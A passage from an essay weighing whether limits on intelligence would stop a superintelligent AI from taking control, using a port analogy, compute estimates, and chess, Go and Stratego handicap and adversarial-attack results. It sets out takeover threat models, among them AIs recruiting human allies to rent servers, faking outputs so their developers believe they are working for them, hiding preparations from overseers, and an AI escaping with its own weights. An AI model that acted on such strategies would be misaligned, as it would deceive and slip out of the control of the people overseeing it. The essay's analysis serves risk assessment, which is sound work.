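The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have set the ceiling too low in the past: at professional pundits in 1980, at "superforecasters" (the small group of people whom Tetlock found to be unusually accurate) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room for improvement. By 2026 AI forecasts could come close to a human superforecaster's, as in a comparison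 in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but a tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

Even if the prediction is right, the port is safe only from plans that need better forecasts or unusual persuasion. An AI could still offer the harbourmaster a deal that really was good for him but not for the port.

### How the position had moved by late 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff", the idea that AI might improve so quickly that institutions had no time to adapt. They also thought people could stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that their framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves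 AI. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

By November, Kapoor and colleagues were founding a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They reject both the belief that a superintelligence would remove every bottleneck and the wish to keep present institutions exactly as they are.

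Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who hears that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases may object that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they also ask whether trials could be faster. On this view, bottlenecks persist partly because people choose to keep them, and people may have good reasons to remove them. Removing them can also give AI more access. If the port let AI run its customs checks, ships would wait less, but an AI trying to take control of the port would already have access to its customs system.

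### Problems with no shortcut

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further than the others in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, from his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He supposes that someone has built an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do, and says he still wouldn't worry. He argues that many real problems have no solution vastly more efficient than the ones people already use, so greater intelligence wouldn't find one. The hero of a television series finds a clever way out because the writers put one in the script, and Hoel thinks people wrongly expect a superintelligence to always find one too.

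Hoel illustrates this with games. A superintelligence with only its king and pawns would lose at chess to a casual player like him. He guesses that great human players with a thirty-second head start would consistently beat it at StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. Thinking a hundred times faster wouldn't help it enough, because the game itself runs no faster. Hoel also describes Conquer the World, a game in which a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth. He compares it to a game of StarCraft in which the AI starts with a single drone and humanity's bases already cover the map.

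Hoel is right that some positions are lost however well one plays, which directly challenges the premise that the world offers a smarter player enough winning moves. But his examples don't show which positions are lost. We can't infer how many shortcuts exist from people's failure to find them, and AlphaFold found one. Hoel also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One of his readers replied that an AI wouldn't need to predict the weather if its plan worked in any weather.

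The reader also questioned the word "consistently" in Hoel's claim that no strategy consistently wins Conquer the World. A strategy that wins one time in twenty doesn't win consistently, but few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything. And if many AIs made the attempt over the years, the chance that at least one would succeed would grow.

Hoel calls the predicament the Kobayashi Maru, after a *Star Trek* training exercise designed to be unwinnable. Captain Kirk won it by secretly reprogramming the simulator. An AI could change its starting position less dramatically, by being useful. Another reader thought it more likely that humanity would hand over control, because letting a superior AI decide would become too tempting to resist. The AI would then not have to start from a single drone, since people would have given it many of the bases before any conflict began.

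## The case that limits slow a superintelligence but do not stop it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of the limits the sceptics describe, but he doesn't expect all of them to hold for long. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

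Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could not transform the world within days, because building hardware and growing cells take time, however clever the person in charge is. He also rejects the forecast that it would change very little because a shortage of data and the habits of society already set the pace of progress. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

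### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei uses an idea from economics to describe what lies between these forecasts. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, over what period, and what else is in short supply.

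Suppose a port has a single crane and an AI draws up its schedule. A better schedule gets more containers ashore until the crane is never idle. After that, better scheduling doesn't help. But if the AI can also order a second crane, the limit lasts only until the second one arrives.

Amodei's five limiting factors differ in how far they might give way over time:

| Factor | Why more intelligence may not help at first | What might loosen the limit later |
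|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments depend on the result of the one before | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly | Tools that act on a complex system directly, such as gene editing, though these don't make chaos predictable |
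| Constraints from humans | Laws govern clinical trials, and people and governments are slow to change their habits | Better-run trials, places with less bureaucracy, or science that makes human trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | Nothing |

Amodei's best evidence that intelligence can get round such limits comes from biology, the field he trained in. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck, and many of them could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the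 immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR story shows that at least one important discovery could have been made earlier if somebody had thought of it. It is weaker evidence about how many other such discoveries remain, because people remember the ones whose ingredients turned out to be available. Amodei's tenfold figure is an experienced biologist's judgement, not a result derived from measurement.

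The fourth factor also differs from the rest because it depends partly on the AI's own goals. Amodei writes that an aligned AI, one whose goals fit with what people want, would not want to break laws or harm anyone. Much of what slows his country of geniuses is therefore its own good behaviour. An AI determined to take the port against people's will would obey the law only as far as people could enforce it.

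### What Amodei has written since

In a New York Times interview, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Dario Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence". He said that chess and Go have an extremely high ceiling, but that the real world has "a lot of limiters". He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems such as those in biology.

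Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. This time he imagined 50 million of them, taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He answered the objection that they would have no bodies by saying they could take over existing robots, design new ones or pay people to do things. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power". He suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

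Greater intelligence can bring diminishing returns in medicine and still bring enormous returns in power. A cancer drug has to work against the cancer, and greater intelligence can't make a five-year trial finish in a week, but an army only has to be better than its opponent. If slow factories hold back both sides equally, the side that designs better weapons for those factories to make still has the advantage.

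Amodei also expects AI to spread quickly through the economy, though not instantly. In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described two exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for how widely people use them. A large company may adopt a coding tool many months after a start-up does, because its lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the models aren't good enough. He pointed out that an AI can read all of a company's messages in minutes, so it should be easier to take on than a new employee. If Patel is right, this delay will shrink as the models improve.

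### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs are smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he considers AIs that are about as capable as people and can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. He supposes that, for some reason, these AIs work together to overthrow humanity, and he thinks they could win if there were enough of them.

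The number of copies could be large because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and more than 5 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on each one.

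Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by trying to switch off their computers, but he expects the AIs to find somewhere safe to run. They might use payment, threats or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers in their own names. They might also fake their outputs so that a company believed its AIs were working on its products when they were working on their own plans. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which would worry most people despite the distance.

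Doubts about the value of extra intelligence don't weaken this argument, because it doesn't require machines to be better than people at anything. It does depend heavily on the copies sharing a goal and coordinating, which Karnofsky assumes in the post without arguing for it. If half the copies sided with the port authority, the two halves would cancel out. Amodei gives one reason to doubt such an even split. Companies train their systems in similar ways, perhaps from a handful of base models, so a flaw in one may appear in many.

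### How many copies could run today?

A rough calculation shows how far present hardware is from Karnofsky's picture. The usual unit is the H100, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts the world's stock of AI computing power at around 20 million H100s, in an article with estimates for the end of 2025. The blogger Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on one H100 does the work of an expert for an hour, on tasks that models can already do. Now suppose that every chip runs copies, that none does anything else, and that a human-level system would need no more computation than Milkweed's models:

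- 20 million chips ÷ 0.5 chips per worker = 40 million workers at any moment.
- A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so each copy running day and night replaces about 4.4 people.
- 40 million × 4.4 = about 175 million full-time workers.

A company with a tenth of the world's chips, roughly the share Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, could run 4 million copies at once and match about 18 million employees. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) used a different method and reached a broadly similar answer: OpenAI had enough computing power to match tens of millions of people, though only for a limited range of work. It compared the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing.

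Milkweed estimates that there are roughly a billion human knowledge workers, so 175 million would be a large workforce but still a minority. The least certain assumption is how much computation each copy needs. If the first system that could replace an expert needed a hundred times as much, because it was larger or thought for longer, the world's chips would run only 400,000 copies.

But at recent rates of growth, even a large error changes the date by only a few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would close a hundredfold shortfall in compute in two years. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect better chips and algorithms to cut the cost of computing a given job at least fourfold a year, which would close the same shortfall in a little over three years. If the tenfold trend lasted a decade, ten billion copies could run for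 every one that can run today, more than the human population. Genewein and colleagues warn that such growth usually meets some obstacle and levels off, and nobody knows when that will happen here.

The same computing power can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. They would do as much thinking as 50 million people, and a million copies may be easier to coordinate than 50 million.

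### Could a superintelligence do more with what already exists?

Some critics think Amodei greatly underrates what intelligence beyond the genius level could do. The LessWrong post predicts that vastly greater intelligence will produce results that look like magic and get round obstacles that seem fundamental to people. For example, it says a superintelligence could develop advanced nanotechnology, or machines built at the scale of molecules, in much less than a couple of decades. Another reader replied that a country of geniuses already is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so the two sides disagree about its effects, not about whether it could exist.

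The critics mainly argue that nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data and laboratories. One commenter pointed out that people differ greatly in ability even though their brains all weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts. It would therefore be a surprising coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out just above the most capable people. The history of CRISPR supports the critics, since biologists had the central fact for 25 years before they had the idea.

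The commenter who compared people's brains went further, arguing that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle experiments beyond those needed to find the laws mostly save computation. Others answered that the laws describe how things change but not what there is to begin with. A mind that had deduced all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is. At the port, it would have to find out the harbourmaster's debts and the code to the gate, because the laws don't specify them. The critics could be right that a superintelligence would need far fewer observations than people do, but it would still need some, and making them takes time.

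### How much does delay protect people?

Sceptics can accept nearly everything Amodei says and still draw a more hopeful conclusion, because if an AI needs years to get round the obstacles, people have that time to notice and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt.

Delay helps only if people see what is happening. Anyone can see a robot factory going up beside the port, but a front company renting servers looks like any other customer. Karnofsky expects some warning signs and compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. The last stage can then be quick even if the preparation took years.

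People keep control of the port if they can notice the AI's attempt to take it and respond before the AI is beyond their reach. Suppose the AI needs 36 months to gather enough money, allies and machines. If the port authority notices after 12 months and takes 18 to respond, it has six months to spare. If the AI hides its preparations for 20 months, the same response comes two months too late. A limit that only slows the AI can therefore decide the outcome, but so can a modest improvement in how well the AI hides its preparations.

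Amodei now wants more time before AI becomes that capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he writes that calls for a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

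In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would delay the danger. He also proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice the danger sooner. Neither measure would make a government act faster once it had noticed the danger, and Amodei estimates that Congress can take several years to act.

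## How much material skill can replace in chess and Go

Hoel's point that some positions are lost however well one plays is easy to test in chess, because the stronger player can give odds by starting without certain pieces. The odds that make a match even show how much material greater skill can replace. Nobody can run this test for an AI trying to gain control of a port, but people have played more than a million odds games against chess engines, and the results have changed considerably since 2023.

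### The Elo formula

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. If a player's opponent has a rating *D* points higher, the player's expected score in a game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect half a point each. Someone 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and each further 400 points divides the expected score by roughly ten.

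The blogger titotal had a rating of about 1100 and put Stockfish 14 at 3549. The expected score follows in three steps:

- *D* = 3549 − 1100 = 2449, and 2449 ÷ 400 = 6.12.
- 10<sup>6.12</sup> is about 1.3 million.
- *E* is therefore about 1 in 1.3 million.

Nobody has played enough games of this kind to check the figure, and the formula is crude when the gap is so large. titotal thought the real chance was even lower, about the same as the chance of accidentally finding a bug in Stockfish's code.

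### titotal's experiment

In 2023 titotal played against full-strength Stockfish with some of Stockfish's pieces removed. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90 per cent of the games by avoiding crude blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the values that beginners learn (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn), titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Exchanging all the bishops and knights left 27 points to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and gave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

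With two extra bishops, titotal won about half the games. With an extra rook, the win rate fell to about 2 per cent. titotal lost some 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and took about 30 more to get a win. A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces. A port authority would have a similar problem if its main asset were an army a week's journey away.

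titotal used the result to answer Miles, who had said there was no point in discussing the details of a fight against a superior opponent. The same reasoning would imply that Stockfish reliably beats an amateur who has an extra queen, and it didn't. titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too great for intelligence to overcome. If people caught a hostile AI early, they might have all the world's armies on their side while the AI still needed them for its electricity. A less intelligent AI that people controlled might also beat a more intelligent one that they didn't.

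One reader replied that catching the AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, because an AI that knew it was behind would not reveal itself. titotal also conceded that the experiment gives very little idea of how large an advantage people would need.

### Engines that expect mistakes

A more basic weakness of the experiment was that Stockfish isn't good at giving odds. It looks for the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search does little to favor a trap that an amateur would probably fall into. A strong human in the same position would set the trap, avoid exchanges and make the game as complicated as possible.

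*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how much this matters using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learnt by playing against itself. Leela examines possible moves and replies, concentrating on those that turn out well for the side making them. After a little searching it finds a trap, but with more searching it finds the reply that defeats the trap and abandons the idea, even though a person with a few seconds to move would have missed that reply. Playing without its queen against a fixed opponent, Leela won 23 per cent of games when it examined 100 positions a move, 35 per cent when it examined 800, and only 25 per cent when it examined 20,000.

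Joshi's remedy has Leela search its own moves as before but model its opponent as a shallower searcher. At each of the opponent's turns, Leela searches normally for a fixed number of visits. From then on it picks the opponent's replies at random, in the proportions in which it had visited them by that point, so a strong reply that only deep analysis would reveal keeps its small initial share. Leela's win rates rose to 37, 58 and 82 per cent at the same three levels of search, and its odds bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

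Developers also trained versions of Leela's neural network specifically for odds games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), one of these versions started each game a knight down in an unofficial online match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. The best earlier result at knight odds was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters.

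### The Jerusalem event

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a November 2025 event where 19 strong players played Leela for prize money at a chess club in Jerusalem. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, which is classical speed. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In 31 games without one of its rooks, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its performance rating (the rating at which the Elo formula predicts that score) was 2321. That would qualify a human for the title of FIDE Master, two steps below grandmaster.

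Leela did better against stronger players, with a performance rating of 2417 against those with titles. This is because it readily allows a draw by repetition when the opening has gone well for the human. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. The 2321 figure may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

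All five people who won simplified into endgames where their extra material was decisive. They also had to play almost perfectly. The chess website Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's, and nobody won with less than 97 per cent. Some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Few of the losers made an obvious blunder. Leela kept the position so complicated that they eventually overlooked something that players of their standard can usually find with enough time.

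### Thinking time

Even the best players in the world struggle when they have less time. Leela started without a rook against identified grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2909, higher than Carlsen's classical rating. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, lost to it 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had earlier lost 14 to 2 at knight odds.

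Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on his own computers, compares the 2909 with the 2321 from Jerusalem. He concludes that the extra thinking time was worth about 600 Elo points to the humans, somewhat more than the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so only the humans had more time. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different people and 31 games is a small sample.

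The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing, because players too easily overlook something simple. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that he saw little difference between a strong grandmaster with three minutes and a 2200-rated player with half an hour. On this view, blitz results are evidence about slower games against weaker players.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a Leela that gave up its queen for one of the human's knights. Players at first had three minutes for the whole game, and Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700,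 won by 20 to 14. Nobody else made an even score at that speed, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day. He said that practising against the bot that gives a full queen had helped.

Kaufman then opened a second challenge, in which Leela started without its knights and players again had three minutes with no extra seconds. He expected that winning would again take someone of about Xiong's strength, though another master, Kacper Drozdowski, had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games with the extra second.

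The table shows roughly what FIDE rating a person needs to break even with Leela. The classical figures are Kaufman's estimates, and the blitz figures come from his estimates and Leela's performance ratings.

| What Leela gives up | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Beyond Nakamura | 2600 |
| A rook | 2900 | 2400 |
| Its queen for a knight | 2600 | No estimate |
| A queen | Nearly 2400 | No estimate |
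| Two knights | No estimate | 2000 |

At classical speed, receiving a rook instead of a knight lowers the rating a person needs by about 200 points, while having ninety minutes instead of three lowers it by about 500 or 600. If conflicts over real assets were at all similar, slowing events down might help a port authority more than hiring more guards. But Leela didn't use the extra time in Jerusalem, and the authority would benefit less if the AI it faced did.

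### Two stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture the other side's stones. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5 (Kwon [권], 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

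Shin won the second game by protecting his early lead, according to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026)). Two stones are worth about 17 points at the start, so he needed only to keep most of that lead. He chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, the same approach as titotal's exchanges. He also had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns. After losing the first game badly, he had thought it would be hard to win even one.

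So a small handicap was enough for an excellent player with plenty of time. Without one, earlier champions lost to Go programs by 4 games to 1 in 2016 and 3 to 0 in 2017, and programs have become much stronger since.

The newspaper also describes a psychological difficulty for the human player, who is almost certain that the program has an answer ready when it starts a fight or leaves one of its own groups of stones undefended. Yudkowsky and Soares call a player efficient relative to you when you can't predict its mistakes, and Shin's caution would be sensible against such a player. But KataGo sometimes leaves a group undefended because it fails to detect that the group is about to die.

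### Mistakes that weaker players can predict

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. An ordinary Go program learns by playing against itself, but theirs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learnt only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

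The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against a KataGo strong enough to beat any human. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, it lost 72 per cent of the time. Yet the attacking program was so bad at Go in general that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learnt the trick from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

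One would expect a known weakness of this kind to be easy to repair, since people can explain to a beginner how to avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defence, and it won 92 per cent of its games with a slight variation of the same trick.
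- Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which the defender learnt to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker learnt to beat the defender. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5 per cent of the defender's computation, still won 81 per cent of its games when the defender examined 512 positions a move.
- Finally they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. The ring attack beat that one too.

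More searching helps the defender. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of results from the same project, reports that the attacker's win rate falls from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when the defender examines 4,096 positions a move. Other attackers do better against deeper searches, and one won 56 per cent of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions a move.

These results count against perfect relative efficiency, even in a game where machines have far outplayed people for years. A program found the weakness after unlimited practice against an opponent that never learnt from losing, so the results don't suggest that people would have found it by themselves. A company could search its own AI for weaknesses this way before giving it access to a port. But an AI that escaped with its own weights could keep learning, and people might have only an outdated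 copy to practise on. An AI could also use the method against people if it had a good enough model of how they behave.

Chess engines have blind spots too. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but can't break through, so Black can draw by moving his king back and forth. People see this almost at once, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Leela does no better. The article concludes that an AI could likewise have failings obvious to a novice and still defeat humanity.

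The chess positions are less useful to a weaker player than the trick in Go, because a player has to reach a position to exploit an opponent's misjudgment of it. One of the article's readers explained that such positions are rare, and that Stockfish's developers could probably correct the error, but a correction hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. In Go, the attackers could bring about the ring of stones in nearly every game.

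### What decides how large a handicap is enough

An engine that starts a queen down can win or draw only if its opponent makes mistakes, so its skill consists of causing enough of them. Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using a computer because a beginner with an extra queen who copied Stockfish's moves would make almost no mistakes that Leela could use. This example supports the sceptics' idea that a port authority with a good AI of its own could keep what it has, provided it could trust that AI.

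The value of extra material depends on how well its owner uses it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman says an extra knight is worth about a thousand Elo points to a player around master level. Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even when he played without a knight against students rated 1800, so the knight was worth 600 points to them. To an average eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50, since both players will soon lose several pieces by accident. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who played without his queen. An authority with cranes, guards and lawyers might get as little from them if it had never practiced using them against a capable opponent.

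People have also tended to underestimate how large a handicap engines could overcome. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* assumed that a pawn was worth about 200 Elo points, so that AlphaZero would fall from 3500 to about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should easily beat it. Leela's developers made a similar estimate in *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, putting their first queen-odds bot at about 1800 on Lichess's scale. By the end of 2025, a person needed a rating of nearly 2400 to break even with that bot's successor at blitz. Using 2400 as the successor's rating, the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1100 would score about one point in 1,800 games against it, although titotal had won nine games in ten against Stockfish at queen odds.

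Some of this difference comes from the speed of play, and a grandmaster with two hours to think might still win easily with an extra queen. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) gives a comparison that avoids most of this problem. When the developers created one of their bots, they expected it to roughly match players rated about 2400 on Lichess in blitz when it started without one of its knights. By July 2025 it was beating players of that level overwhelmingly when it started without either knight.

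These gains can't continue forever, because an engine with only its king can't win. But the early estimates of how much extra material people would need were poor, because they were made before developers had done most of their work on playing from behind. An estimate of how much protection a port needs could be too low for a similar reason if it is based on AIs that nobody has trained to take ports. But the developers could test each change against people willing to play again, and the queen-odds bot alone had played nearly 700,000 games by December 2025. An AI could study how people had guarded other ports, but its failed attempts on this one would alert the guards.

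## How far war and business resemble games

Two chess players start with the same pieces, see the whole board and can play again tomorrow. None of this would be true of an AI and a port authority fighting over a port. The messiness of the real world, which sceptics often cite against the chess comparison, can help either side.

| Feature of chess | What war and business have instead | Whom the difference helps |
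|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | New weapons, tools and legal devices | The more intelligent side, if it has the means to make or use them |
| Full information | Secrets, bluffs and guesses | Mostly the more intelligent side, though nobody can deduce a fact that has left no trace |
| No chance events | Weather, breakdowns and accidents | The weaker side in a single attempt, much less over many |
| Equal starting forces | One side may own almost everything | Whoever starts ahead |
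| One opponent | Allies, neutrals and traitors | Either side, since a good negotiator can divide opponents but a threat can unite them |
| One side's gain is the other's loss | Both sides can gain, or both can lose | Either side, since it makes deals possible but also rewards stubbornness |
| Free replays | Few rehearsals or none | The weaker side, unless the stronger has an accurate simulator |
| A clear end | Losers recover and try again | Whichever side can survive a defeat |

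Researchers can study several of these differences separately, because other games have hidden information, simultaneous moves or negotiation, and programs now play many of them very well.

### Hidden information

In chess, the best move depends only on the position, while in poker it also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If someone bets heavily only with strong cards, the other players soon learn to fold, so a good player sometimes bets heavily with weak cards, at random.

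Randomness can protect a weaker player. Suppose the port has two gates and one patrol, and a thief has to choose a gate. If the guards toss a coin each night to choose which gate to patrol and keep the result secret, the thief gets in half the time, however intelligent he is. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The guards can work out their strategy in their heads. With hundreds of entrances and years of decisions, the right probabilities are much harder to find, and machines have become better than people at finding good ones.

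Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm finished in 2019, played 10,000 hands of six-player Texas hold'em against professionals, five at a time. After a statistical correction for luck, it won nearly five big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). It won despite facing several opponents, but poker's rules forbid players from teaming up, which a port authority and its allies could do.

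Poker also hides rather little information. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, and the methods behind the best poker programs require too much computation when much more is hidden. In Stratego, a board game that resembles a small war, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements.

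*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which learnt Stratego by playing against itself. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the game's largest online platform and reached third place in the all-time ranking. It also learnt to bluff. In one game it chased an opponent's piece with a low-ranked Scout, as if the Scout were its highest piece, the 10. The opponent tried to capture the supposed 10 with a Spy, and lost the Spy.

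Another of DeepNash's games suggests how valuable information can be. DeepNash had lost two valuable pieces, a 7 and an 8, but its opponent hadn't identified any of its remaining pieces. The opponent had revealed a 10, a 9, an 8 and two 7s. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and won. A port authority whose budgets and guard rosters are public records would be like a player who starts with most pieces revealed, as would an AI whose developers could read all its messages.

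By 2025 a program could beat the best Stratego player in the world. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built the program, Ataraxos, and describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It cost a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos learns by playing against itself, then trains a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move it generates several plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against each and shifts towards the ones that turn out well.

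Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that couldn't adapt to him. The attackers of KataGo needed far more than 20 games to find its blind spot, so Ataraxos may still have one.

A program called Obscuro achieved a similar result in Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. It beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025).

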